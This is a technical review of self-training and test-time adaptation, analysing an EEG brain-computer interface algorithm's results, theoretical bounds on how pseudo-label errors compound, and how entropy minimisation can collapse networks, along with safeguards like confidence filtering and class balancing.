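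Imagining a hand movement changes the strength of certain brain rhythms over the areas that control movement. To measure this, the team split each signal into ten overlapping frequency bands between 8 and 30 Hz. Within each band, common spatial patterns (CSP) finds weighted sums of the electrode signals whose variance differs as much as possible between left-hand and right-hand trials. Each feature is the logarithm of one sum's share of the variance during the three seconds after the cue. The CSP weights come from the labelled training data, and the algorithm as listed never refits them. If the electrode cap sits a centimetre further back on the test day, the new classifiers still use features computed with weights that no longer match the electrode positions.

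### Three pairings of labeller and classifier

The algorithm labels new trials for the training set and predicts what the user means. Raza and colleagues tried three ways of dividing these tasks between nearest neighbours and linear classifiers. In the proposed version, nearest neighbours label the trials and linear classifiers make the predictions. In the second, linear classifiers do both, and a trial joins the training set if their predicted probability is high enough. In the third, nearest neighbours do both.

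They tested each pairing with a single classifier, which they replaced at every update, and with an ensemble. They updated the classifier or ensemble either after every ten trials or after each confirmed shift. The table shows average accuracy in per cent; guessing would give 50%.

| Data | Labels from | Predictions from | Single, every ten trials | Single, after shifts | Ensemble, every ten trials | Ensemble, after shifts |
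|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | Neighbours | Linear | 78.86 | 79.01 | 80.86 | 81.48 |
| 2A | Linear | Linear | 77.39 | 78.63 | 79.09 | 77.78 |
| 2A | Neighbours | Neighbours | 52.70 | 52.62 | 52.62 | 52.31 |
| 2B | Neighbours | Linear | 70.90 | 70.72 | 74.26 | 74.65 |
| 2B | Linear | Linear | 66.74 | 66.93 | 66.22 | 66.76 |
| 2B | Neighbours | Neighbours | 51.78 | 51.98 | 51.78 | 51.98 |

The proposed pairing with an ensemble and shift detection had the highest average accuracy on both datasets, but accuracy varied widely between participants. On 2B, one participant reached 94.4%, while two others stayed at 54.7% and 53.1%, even though the algorithm added 13 and 12 classifiers for them.

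### Detection or a fixed schedule

The detector's first stage issued an average of 10.77 warnings per person on 2A and 17.55 on 2B. The second stage confirmed 5.55 of them on 2A and 10.33 on 2B, so detection avoided well over half of the scheduled updates.

Detection had much less effect on accuracy. With neighbour labels and an ensemble, it raised accuracy by 0.62 points on 2A, or about one trial in 144 per person (p = 0.156). On 2B the gain was 0.39 points, or little more than one trial in 320; six people gained, one lost and two stayed the same. Raza and colleagues report p = 0.0425 for the 2B gain and count it as significant. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, but an exact version of that test on the published accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.06. The 2B comparison was also one of twenty for the proposed version, and they did not correct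 for the number of comparisons. When linear classifiers supplied the labels on 2A, the ensemble was 1.3 points more accurate on the fixed schedule than with detection.

These comparisons don't show whether the detector triggered updates at good times, because the scheduled and detector-based systems differ in both the timing and the number of their updates. A fairer control would make the same number of updates as the detector-based system, but at random times. The study has no such control.

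Many of the warnings could also be due to chance. A related chapter, *Covariate Shift Detection based Non-Stationary Adaptation in Motor-Imagery based Brain-Computer Interface* (Raza and Rathee, 2018), set the detector's band at two standard deviations (L = 2). If forecast errors follow a bell curve, 4.6% of them fall outside that band even when nothing has changed, which would mean 6.6 warnings in 144 trials and 14.6 in 320. If the 2019 study used the same setting, the detector issued only three or four more warnings per person than a stable signal would produce.

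### What the ensemble contributed

When both methods used neighbour labels and updated after confirmed shifts, the ensemble was more accurate than the single classifier by 2.5 points on 2A and 3.9 on 2B. All nine people gained on 2B, but one person's 9.7-point improvement accounts for more than two fifths of the average gain on 2A. Raza and colleagues found both average gains statistically significant, and both are larger than the effects of detection.

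However, when the linear classifiers labelled the trials themselves, the ensemble was slightly less accurate than the single classifier on both datasets. This may be because a linear classifier changes very little when it retrains on its own confident predictions, so the ensemble's members are nearly identical and voting adds little. Neighbour labels differ from the linear classifier's predictions more often, so later members learn different boundaries.

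The tests covered only one or two sessions after training. Raza and colleagues think accuracy may drop over many sessions or days, and suggest replacing old classifiers with updated ones.

### How a labeller near chance could help

The neighbour rule was right on only about 52% of trials when it classified them itself. For six of the nine people in 2A, its accuracy was identical in all four versions, so enlarging its pool apparently changed its decisions little. Yet the same rule supplied the labels for the most accurate system. Raza and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted labels were correct, so any explanation for this is an inference.

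The most obvious explanation is the threshold. The 52% accuracy covers all trials, including those the filter would reject, and the accepted ones may be more reliable. But this can be only a partial explanation. Suppose the rule is right on 80% of the trials it accepts and on half of those it rejects. Its overall accuracy would then be 52.3% only if it accepted about 8% of the trials, or 11 out of 144.

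A second explanation is that a linear classifier can benefit from new inputs even if their labels are random. Take a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. On Monday, left-hand trials average −1 and right-hand trials +1, so the boundary is at 0. On Thursday both classes have moved up by 1, and the best boundary is now at 1. There are 72 trials per class on each day. The system adds all the Thursday trials to Monday's, labels them in one of several ways, and puts its boundary midway between the new class averages:

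| Labels for the Thursday trials | Class averages | Boundary | Error on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen classifier) | −1 and 1 | 0 | 26% |
| The frozen classifier's own | −0.92 and 1.38 | 0.23 | 22% |
| Coin flips | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 19% |
| True labels | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 19% |

Labels assigned by coin flip move the boundary exactly as far as true labels do, because both split the Thursday trials equally between the two classes and so pull the midpoint towards Thursday's overall average. The frozen classifier's own labels are 74% correct but move the boundary less than half as far, because it labels everything above 0 "right" and everything below 0 "left", which reinforces its existing boundary.

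This agrees with one of the results, that neighbour labels gave more accurate linear classifiers than the linear classifiers' own labels did. But the example covers only the position of the boundary. With twenty or more features, the boundary's direction also matters, and random labels make it harder to find because they draw the class averages together. The effect also depends on balanced labels. If the neighbour rule labelled every Thursday trial "right", the averages would stay at −1 and 1 and the boundary would not move.

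If this explanation is correct, much of the benefit comes from recentring the classifier on the new session, which a system could do without pseudo-labels. An engineer could test this by shuffling the neighbour labels before retraining and checking whether accuracy falls.

### The missing frozen classifier

Raza and colleagues don't report how well f₁ performs by itself on the same features, so readers can't tell how much of the 81.48% comes from adaptation and how much from the features and the linear classifier. Some of the adapted versions may even have performed worse than no adaptation.

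The paper's comparisons don't fill this gap. Five standard ensemble methods, such as bagging and AdaBoost, reached at most 75.15% on 2A and 62.08% on 2B. But a single linear classifier with its own labels beat all five on both datasets, so the type of classifier may explain more of the difference than the method of adaptation. For 2A, the team also quotes results for five methods that mainly improve the filtering or the features. The best of these, a variant of CSP that also learns frequency filters, reached 79.78%, which is 1.7 points below the full algorithm and slightly above its single-classifier version.

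Earlier papers from the same group do include frozen classifiers. *Covariate shift-adaptation using a transductive learning model for handling non-stationarity* (2014), by Raza, Prasad and colleagues, introduced transductive relabelling for 2B and reported an improvement over a traditional classifier. *Adaptive learning with covariate shift-detection for motor imagery-based brain–computer interface* (2016), by Raza, Cecotti, Li and Prasad, gives full results for both datasets. Its system had the same kind of detector and neighbour rule but used only two frequency bands and a single linear support vector machine, which it retrained after each confirmed shift.

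| Version in 2016 | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 73.46 | 65.23 |
| Neighbour labels, same settings for everyone | 74.07 | 66.15 |
| Neighbour labels, settings chosen per person | 74.92 | 69.72 |
| True labels, but only for correctly predicted trials | 73.84 | 67.88 |
| Trained on all test trials with their true labels | 76.70 | 73.33 |

With the same settings for everyone, adaptation raised accuracy by less than one point on either dataset. Choosing the settings per person increased the gain to 1.5 points on 2A and 4.5 on 2B. On 2B, much of the gain came from one participant, whose accuracy rose from 65.6% to 83.1% with individual settings but did not change with shared ones.

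The last row is an upper limit on what better pseudo-labels alone could achieve, because the classifier already had access to the correct labels. CSE-UAEL exceeded it on both datasets three years later, so the ten frequency bands, the different classifier or the voting must have contributed.

Raza and Rathee come closest to the missing comparison. They used the same ten bands, electrodes and sessions of 2A, with a single linear support vector machine. Their frozen version scored 74.17%, and the version with neighbour labels scored 78.41%. If a frozen linear discriminant classifier also scored about 74%, adaptation with one classifier would have added about five points and the ensemble another two and a half. But they describe their baseline only as "CSP features", so it may not have used all ten bands, in which case part of the gain would come from the features.

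In the same experiment, a version with true labels reached 77.09%, less than the version with pseudo-labels. The true-label version added only the trials that the classifier had already predicted correctly, so it left out the ones that could have corrected the classifier. The difference is about two trials per person, too small to suggest that pseudo-labels are better than true ones.

### Newer methods for online EEG

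More recent systems use small neural networks and update after every trial instead of waiting for a shift. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Augmented Online Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Motor Imagery*, developed one called MOPC for users who have provided no training data. Five networks learn from other people's labelled recordings and classify each of the new user's trials by averaging their probabilities. A memory holds the latest 24 trials. After each new trial, one of the five networks takes a single training step on the memory, changing only the scale and offset in its normalisation layers. The training objective has three parts:

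- The prediction should stay the same when the program blanks out a random 0.8 seconds of the signal.
- Predictions should be confident.
- The network should fit its pseudo-labels. Those that resemble other remembered trials with the same label count more, as do those of the rarer class.

The memory also serves to rescale incoming signals to match the training data. An update takes about 40 to 60 milliseconds.

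*Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation more like CSE-UAEL's, in which the system learns from a person's own earlier sessions. Its method, MRieHy, rescales new signals using the average covariance between electrodes over the latest 32 samples. The classifier doesn't change during use, so it is never trained on pseudo-labels.

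The two studies tested several of the same methods. Tent makes a network's predictions more confident by adjusting its normalisation layers, and CoTTA trains a network on the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself. T-TIME is the EEG method that weights its networks without labels. The first two columns of results are from two-class tests on new people, and the last two are from four-class tests on later days, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. OpenBMI covers 54 people, and the Stieger2021 test used seven people with eleven sessions each.

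| Method | 2B, new person | OpenBMI, new person | 2A, next day | Stieger2021, later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 76.3 | 73.6 | 68.2 | 52.5 |
| Tent | 77.5 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| CoTTA | 78.3 | 74.1 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| T-TIME | 79.0 | 75.3 | 64.5 | 49.9 |
| MOPC | 81.2 | 78.9 | – | – |
| MRieHy | – | – | 71.2 | 54.1 |

Adaptation helped every time the network was used on a new person. When the network had been trained on data from the same person's earlier days, Tent and T-TIME made it worse on both datasets, and CoTTA made it worse on one. A network already trained on the user's data probably makes fewer errors that adaptation could remove, although the studies also differed in their networks and number of classes.

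The losses of T-TIME and a simple pseudo-label method may come mostly from recalculating the normalisation statistics rather than from wrong pseudo-labels. Li and colleagues also tested a method that only recalculates these statistics from the new signals and uses no labels or pseudo-labels. Its accuracy was 64.6% on 2A and 48.9% on Stieger2021, and T-TIME and the simple pseudo-label method both ended within one point of these figures. Tent's accuracy was about four points lower than the statistics-only method's on each dataset.

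MRieHy's advantage over the frozen network is also hard to attribute to adaptation. It combines the network's features with the covariances, and a version with only the network's features reached 66.3% on 2A, below the frozen network. The study tests two ways of rescaling the signals but no version without rescaling, so the gain may come from combining the features.

Zhang and colleagues also report no result for five frozen networks that vote without adapting, so part of MOPC's 5-point gain on 2B may come from the ensemble. Removing MOPC's memory lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 77.7%. The size of the memory made little difference, since accuracy was still 80.6% with only eight trials.

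MOPC improved accuracy least for the two people in 2B whom CSE-UAEL also classified little better than chance. Their accuracy rose by 1.8 and 0.9 points, compared with 7.5 to 8.8 points for the three people who gained most. Zhang and colleagues explain that adaptation moves the boundary between classes, which helps only if the network already partly separates them. Uneven class sizes also reduced the benefit. When the researchers removed half of the right-hand trials from 2B, MOPC's lead over the frozen network fell from 5.0 to 2.1 points.

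The frozen network's 76.3% on 2B is higher than CSE-UAEL's 74.65%, although it had no labelled trials from the user and CSE-UAEL had 400. It did have about 5,760 trials from other people, and it learned its own features instead of relying on CSP. Someone building such an interface today may therefore gain more from a better starting classifier than from a more elaborate way of adapting a weak one.

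These accuracies all come from replayed recordings, in which the participants could not respond to the adapting classifier. In real use, people see what the interface does and may change how they imagine a movement, which changes the signals the classifier learns from next. Chowdhury, Raza and colleagues, in *Online Covariate Shift Detection based Adaptive Brain-Computer Interface*, applied shift detection in this setting with an interface that triggers a hand exoskeleton for rehabilitation.

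## How self-training errors compound

In self-training, the labels from one round become training data for the next, so a mistake in one round can cause more mistakes later. How quickly the mistakes build up depends largely on how much the inputs change between rounds.

Suppose two equally common classes have centres at −1 and +1, with the inputs of each class spread evenly within 0.4 of its centre, and the threshold is at 0. Each time the classes move, the system labels the new batch with the current threshold, then sets the new threshold midway between the average inputs on each side. If both centres move right by 0.5, the left class lies between −0.9 and −0.1, so the old threshold still labels every input correctly, and the new threshold is 0.5. After five such moves, the threshold has moved by 2.5 and the system has labelled every input correctly.

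If the centres jump by 2.5 at once, the negative inputs land between 1.1 and 1.9, and the old threshold labels everything positive, leaving no inputs labelled negative to average. If the system keeps the old negative average of −1, the new threshold is 0.75. This is still below every input, so further retraining changes nothing and half of the outputs stay wrong.

With moves of 0.7, the errors build up gradually. The table shows the percentage of negative inputs that each threshold mislabels after each move.

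| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted threshold | 13 | 27 | 42 | 56 | 67 |
| Frozen threshold | 13 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the inputs first shift, a few negatives cross the threshold and are labelled positive. They pull the positive average down, so the refitted threshold is too low, and more negatives cross it at the next shift. The refitted threshold still does much better than the frozen one, so adaptation can beat doing nothing even when errors compound.

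### A bound that grows exponentially

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit on how fast these errors can grow. Their main assumptions are:

- The classifier is linear, with score w·x + b, and the length of w is at most R. Training tries to give every input a score of at least 1 on the correct side, which requires a margin of 1/R between the boundary and the data.
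- In every round, some classifier of this kind has a loss of at most α*. It can be a different one each time, so the theory covers real drift as well as covariate shift.
- Within each class, no input moves further than ρ between rounds, and ρ is less than 1/R.
- The classes stay equally common from round to round.

The loss is the ramp loss, which is 0 for a score of at least 1 on the correct side, 1 for any score on the wrong side, and in between for a correct but small score. If the old classifier h had loss L_old(h) on the previous data, the retrained classifier h′ satisfies, with high probability,

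L_new(h′) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L_old(h) + α* + a sampling term.

The sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs per round.

The factor comes from counting the inputs that could cross the decision boundary. A move of at most ρ changes a score by at most ρR, so only inputs that the old classifier got wrong, or got right with a score below ρR, can end up with a wrong pseudo-label. Each of these already had a loss of at least 1 − ρR, so they make up at most L_old(h)/(1 − ρR) of the data. The bound includes this share twice because wrong pseudo-labels increase the best classifier's loss on the pseudo-labelled data, and the retrained classifier's loss on the true labels may be higher again by the same amount.

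Even if the inputs barely move, the factor is 2. With α* = 0 and unlimited data, a loss of 1% could double each round, reaching 64% after six. After the seventh, the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer informative. If the inputs move by half the margin each round, the factor is 4 and the bound becomes uninformative after four rounds. For a classifier with an initial loss of 25%, which is more realistic for EEG, the bound reaches 100% after two rounds even with a factor of 2.

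Kumar and colleagues also construct a stream on which the error does grow exponentially. The following version changes one position and uses a margin of 1. The negative inputs, half of the total, all stay at −10. The positive inputs start at 1, except for 1% of the total, which start at −0.49, on the wrong side of a boundary at 0. In the first round, another 0.5% of the inputs move from 1 to 0.5, which is still on the correct side, and retraining leaves the boundary where it was. In the second round, they move to −0.49 and the classifier labels them negative. Then 1% of the inputs make the same two moves, then 2%, then 4%, and so on. The error rises from 1% to 32.5% over twelve rounds, and then to 50% when the last positive inputs cross.

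A boundary at −5 would have classified everything correctly throughout, but the mislabelled inputs keep the boundary at 0. A frozen classifier would have made the same errors here, so self-training neither helped nor did extra harm. The published version puts the mislabelled inputs at −0.1, where moving the boundary left would lower the ramp loss, so retraining would correct the labels.

Adapting directly to a distant distribution can fail completely under the same assumptions. In another of their examples, each input has two features. Positive inputs start at (1, 1), move to (1, 1/3) and end at (1, −1/3), while negative inputs mirror them. The initial classifier uses only the second feature, so it mislabels every final input, and training on those labels preserves the mistake. If the system first trains on the intermediate inputs, its pseudo-labels for them are all correct. Their second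 feature is too small to provide the required margin, so the new classifier has to rely mainly on the first feature and classifies the final inputs correctly.

Experiments on handwritten digits showed the same contrast. A network trained on nearly upright digits was 31.9% accurate on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training directly on the rotated digits gave 33.0%, and self-training through successive rotations gave 87.9%. Pooling all the unlabelled digits without using their order gave 38.0%. Kumar and colleagues also replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures containing a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Accuracy was then 33.5%, so the inputs themselves have to change gradually, not just the mix of inputs in the stream.

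Self-training can increase a classifier's loss even when the distribution doesn't change. After T rounds, the loss is at most T + 1 times its initial value, whereas a frozen classifier's loss stays the same. A single unnecessary round can double the loss, which is a reason to test for a shift before updating.

Errors don't always accumulate. Kumar and colleagues also studied classes that form round bell curves of equal width. For these classes, each round of self-training finds the new best classifier exactly if the initial classifier is close to the best possible one, the shifts are small, and unlabelled data are unlimited. They assumed, but did not prove, that training finds the best solution near the previous one.

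### A bound that grows linearly

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much smaller bound for the same procedure. After T rounds with n inputs each, the loss is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where ε₀ is the initial loss and Δ is the average distance between successive distributions. O and Õ hide constants and, in the second case, logarithms. Each round now adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. If each adds at most two percentage points, a loss of 1% reaches at most 15% after seven rounds, when the doubling bound has already passed 100%.

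Kumar and colleagues limit how far any input can move, while Wang and colleagues can use the average movement, so a few outliers matter much less. Their bound also covers nonlinear classifiers and many other loss functions, provided that small changes in their inputs cause only small changes in their outputs. It doesn't require a good classifier to exist in every round or the class frequencies to stay fixed, because it measures distance over inputs and labels together.

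The linear bound is consistent with the stream on which error grows exponentially, because Δ already includes that growth. In that stream, the share of inputs that move doubles every two rounds, and so does the average movement.

The linear bound does not show that self-training beats a frozen classifier. Its proof starts from a lemma that any fixed classifier's loss changes between two distributions by at most a constant times the distance between them. Applying this lemma T times to the frozen classifier gives ε₀ + O(TΔ), without the sampling terms. The proof also allows the old classifier's raw scores as pseudo-labels, which that classifier already fits perfectly. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, replacing definite labels with probabilities lowered accuracy on rotated digits from 83.8% to 44.1%, because training a network on its own probabilities changes it little.

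The bound is more useful for choosing how often to update. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that more intermediate rounds accumulate more pseudo-label errors but also provide more data. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the final error fell and then rose as they added rounds between the same start and end.

### How a network collapses

Many test-time methods change the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the predicted probability of each class. This can sharpen correct predictions, but it also makes wrong ones more confident.

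A two-class example shows when this leads to collapse. Let s be the network's score for the positive class, so its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A small step that lowers the entropy changes s in proportion to s·p(1 − p), which moves s further from zero. Suppose the update can change only an offset added to every score, and a shift has raised all scores by the amount in the second column. The last column shows the average push on the offset.

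| Original scores of the two classes | Rise due to the shift | Push from entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.038 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.095 |

The update reduces the bias when the classes are far apart but increases it when they are close together, and these increases get larger as the bias grows. Eventually all the scores are positive and every update raises them further. Entropy is then close to its minimum, so the training objective looks good even though the network predicts only one class.

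Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, observed both outcomes in networks that detect tumours in tissue images. They trained a network on images from one hospital and tested it on images from others, where about half the images showed tumours. At one hospital, entropy minimisation reduced the share of images the network classified as normal from 62.8% to 52.4%. At another, it raised that share from 85.0% to 100%.

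A network can be biased towards some classes before adaptation begins. Nielen and colleagues attribute this bias to features from different classes moving together while the network's decision boundary stays fixed. In a test with foggy photographs from 1,000 classes, the network initially labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", perhaps because fog looks like steam, when the true share was 0.2%. Entropy minimisation raised the share labelled "geyser" to 99.3%.

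Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, proved part of this process for vision-language models. If image corruption makes the features similar enough, the model ranks the same class first for every image. The average probability of that class is then at least exp(−H), where H is the average entropy. This lower bound is 61% when H is 0.5 and 90% when H is 0.1, so minimising entropy drives the probability towards 100%. The bound applies only once the model already gives every image the same label, so the proof explains why collapse becomes complete, but not how a moderate bias becomes a severe one.

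*ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that weaker networks, whose predictions provide less reliable training signals, are also more likely to collapse. At first, confidence still gives some indication of whether a pseudo-label is correct. Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, found that wrong pseudo-labels tended to come with higher entropy than correct ones across 75,000 corrupted images. But they treat very low entropy as a sign that the network has become overconfident.

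### What happens over long streams

Short tests can miss this kind of failure. Hoang and colleagues define collapse as the point where a model stops predicting one or more classes that still occur in the stream. They analysed a simple classifier that keeps a running estimate of each class's centre and updates it with pseudo-labelled inputs. Let D be the true distance between the centres of classes 0 and 1, and d the distance from the estimated centre of class 0 to the true centre of class 1. On average,

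d_t − d_(t−1) ≤ η·p₀·(D − d_(t−1)/(1 − ε_t)),

where η is the update rate, p₀ is the share of class 0 in the stream, and ε is the share of class-0 pseudo-labels that are wrong.

With D = 2, η = 0.05 and two equally common classes, the class-0 estimate starts at d = 2. In the first step, it moves towards class 1 by at least 0.006 if 10% of the class-0 labels are wrong, and by at least 0.021 if 30% are wrong. For a fixed ε, the bound no longer guarantees movement towards class 1 once d reaches (1 − ε)D. But as the estimate moves, more class-1 inputs can be labelled class 0, which raises ε and allows further movement. At full collapse, every input is labelled class 0, and the centre of the class-0 estimate is halfway between the two classes.

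A simulation with 6,000 inputs followed this pattern when the researchers flipped 10% of the correct class-1 pseudo-labels at every step. Without the flips, the classifier remained accurate. The simulation therefore shows how a steady error in one direction can affect a classifier, but not that self-training produces such an error on its own.

In their experiments with neural networks, they repeated the same 15 image corruptions 20 times, with no artificial flips. Consecutive images often belonged to the same few classes. The table shows error rates in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, which contains small images from ten classes, and on ImageNet-C. RoTTA trains a network on pseudo-labels from a slowly changing copy, EATA minimises entropy on selected inputs, and TRIBE is another self-training method. PeTTA, the team's own method, slows its updates as the features move away from their original values.

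| Method | CIFAR-10-C, round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 | ImageNet-C, round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

After one round on ImageNet-C, EATA had the lowest error rate of the methods compared, and every adaptive method beat the frozen network. By round 20, only PeTTA still beat it. TRIBE's error rate rose slowly for ten rounds, then jumped from 85.0% to 96.5% between rounds 11 and 12, so a slow rise in error can precede a sudden failure. On CIFAR-10-C, TRIBE looked stable for 20 rounds but also began to fail when the test was extended to 40.

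The networks tended to merge similar classes. After its collapse on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labelled almost every animal "deer" and labelled vehicles "airplane". This fits the analysis, in which classes with nearby centres are easier to confuse.

Collapse also occurred without repetition. Hoang and colleagues tested RoTTA and a frozen network on a stream of 5.1 million images whose corruptions kept changing without a fixed cycle. The frozen network's error rate stayed between 83% and 84%. RoTTA's was already 85% in the second of twelve intervals and had reached 100% by the middle of the stream.

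Text models can deteriorate in the same way. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, adapted a question-answering model over eleven tasks, including questions with typing errors, questions in other languages, and trivia. Without adaptation, 55.9% of its answers matched the correct answer exactly. The team tried three different orders of the same tasks:

| Method | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
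|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| Tent | 36.0 | 19.7 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA | 47.7 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| SAR | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.4 |
| CTTA-T | 57.7 | 57.6 | 57.7 |

Tent's and CoTTA's results vary widely with the order of the tasks, which suggests that the damage carries over from one task to the next. If each task's updates affected only that task, the order would hardly matter. Starting with a sturdier version of the model helped Tent in Order 6, where it scored 55.9% compared with 59.9% without adaptation, but in Order 5 it still fell to 23.1%.

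In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, selecting only confident predictions did worse than using no filter, which they attribute to confident wrong predictions after a shift. CTTA-T also refines its predictions and regularly restores some of its original parameters. Without that restoration, it scored only 39.5% in Order 6.

### Wrong labels in a growing ensemble

In the EEG algorithm of Raza and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour rule labels new inputs using the pool of training examples, not the ensemble's predictions. A wrong prediction by the ensemble therefore never becomes a training label, but a wrong label already in the pool can spread to later inputs.

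Suppose the algorithm accepts 25 trials after the first confirmed shift and mislabels five of them. The training set already has 144 correctly labelled trials, so the five errors make up only 3% of the enlarged pool and may hardly change the second classifier. But they lie among the new inputs, and the neighbour rule uses only the nearest examples. If three of a new trial's five nearest neighbours have the same wrong label and the threshold is low enough, that trial gets the wrong label too. It then becomes another mislabelled neighbour for later trials.

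Each new classifier trains on the whole pool. After five updates, the first five wrong labels are in the training data of five of the six ensemble members, while a correct label added at the fifth update reaches only the newest member. The oldest pseudo-labels therefore affect the most votes, although the system assigned them when it had the least data from the new conditions. Relabelling a trial later doesn't fully correct the error, because the old label stays in the pool and the system doesn't retrain earlier members.

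Ensemble members that learned the same mistake agree with one another, so agreement can rise while accuracy falls. A network's confidence is similarly misleading when it rises as the network collapses.

Keeping the source data slows the build-up of errors. Maharana and colleagues describe the usual form of continual test-time adaptation, in which the system has no access to source data during use and the original model is its fixed reference point. The EEG algorithm keeps all its labelled trials, so every member learns from correct examples of both classes. If each test trial is added only once, true labels make up at least half of the training set on dataset 2A, which has equal numbers of training and test trials, and at least 56% on 2B. If the program instead adds trials again at every update, true labels make up only 19% in the earlier example with ten evenly spaced shifts.

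These shares apply to the whole training set. If the new inputs are far from the old ones, all of a trial's nearest neighbours may be pseudo-labelled, and then the source data do not affect its label. The ensemble could remain accurate on inputs like Monday's while giving every input from Thursday the same class.

Keeping source data can also stop a classifier from following a real change. In the earlier example, the threshold followed moves of 0.5 without error. If it instead trains on 72 source inputs and ten new ones per class after each move, the refitted threshold after the first move is only 0.06 instead of 0.5. After the second move, it mislabels 42% of the negative inputs. The source data protect the classifier against wrong pseudo-labels by making it respond less to all pseudo-labels, including correct ones.

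The first classifier, which learned only from true labels, is still available if the later members fail. But after five updates it has just one of six equal votes, so it cannot outvote the others when they share a mistake. An engineer could track how often it disagrees with them. More frequent disagreement would show that the ensemble has moved away from its original behaviour, but not whether it has improved.

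The published results don't show how quickly errors accumulate in this algorithm. The recordings include the true labels, so someone could replay them through the algorithm and count the wrong labels in the pool after each update. A second replay, with the first few wrong labels corrected, would show how many later errors they had caused.

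## Limiting the damage from wrong labels

Engineers have tested most safeguards on image networks, where they can run millions of inputs through an adapting network and check whether it becomes less accurate than a frozen copy. The simplest safeguard is to leave uncertain predictions out of training.

### Filtering by confidence

The EEG algorithm rejects a trial when its neighbours disagree too much. Network methods apply a similar test to the network's own probabilities. EATA, for example, trains only on predictions whose entropy is below 0.4·ln C, where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 2.76, compared with a maximum possible entropy of 6.91. A prediction that spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes passes if it gives one class 70%, but not if it gives that class 50%.

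Filtering out low-confidence predictions helps as long as wrong predictions tend to be less confident than correct ones. As a network starts to collapse, its mistakes become more confident, and the filter lets more of them through. Once the network assigns every input to one class with near certainty, the filter rejects nothing.

EATA has a second filter against this. It skips an input if the predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity of 0.05 or more with the average of all earlier predictions, so a class that already dominates gets fewer updates. That limit suits only tasks with many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 with the average. With two equally common classes, the similarity is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so a two-class EEG system with the same limit would skip every trial and never adapt.

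In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested the two filters without any other safeguard, in a version called ETA. They used CCC, their benchmark of image corruptions that change gradually over 7.5 million images. On streams of medium difficulty, ETA averaged 1.1% accuracy, compared with 17.3% for the frozen network.

The entropy limit can also fail abruptly, and an engineer without labels would have no warning. With the full EATA method, which adds an anchor to the original parameters, average accuracy over all the streams stayed between 27.8% and 30.8% for limits from 0.1·ln C to 0.6·ln C, then fell to 0.3% at 0.7·ln C.

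The learning rate also matters. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) ran EATA's filters without the anchor. At a learning rate chosen for stability, none of three runs collapsed and the error rate averaged 50.8%. At 60 times that learning rate, four of eight runs collapsed and the error rate averaged 77.0%.

### Keeping the predicted classes in balance

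A filter checks each prediction separately, so it can't detect that the network has started to overuse a class. Amar and Lindenbaum's method, SCALAR, corrects recent predictions as a group. It stores the latest 1,024 predictions and a target frequency for each class, equal across classes by default. It then alternates between scaling each class's probabilities so that their total matches the target and rescaling each prediction so that its probabilities add up to 1 again. After five rounds, the adjusted probabilities for the newest batch serve as training targets alongside the original ones.

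Suppose a two-class system gives four trials probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "left". These add up to 3, but an equal split requires 2. Balancing multiplies the odds of "left" by about 0.3 in every trial, which lowers the probabilities to 0.73, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.31. The labels of the last two trials therefore change to "right". This has probably corrected two labels if two of the four were right-hand trials, but it has created two errors if all four were left-hand trials.

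Amar and Lindenbaum tested this risk on ImageNet-C streams in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images at any time. The table shows error rates in per cent. For the last column, the target was the true class frequencies, which would not be available in deployment.

| Speed of adaptation | No balancing | Target: equal classes | Target: true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
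| Medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Low | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |

At high speed, two of the three runs without balancing collapsed. Balancing prevented collapse even when its target was badly wrong. At low speed, adaptation was already stable without balancing, and balancing with the equal target raised the error rate by 1.6 points.

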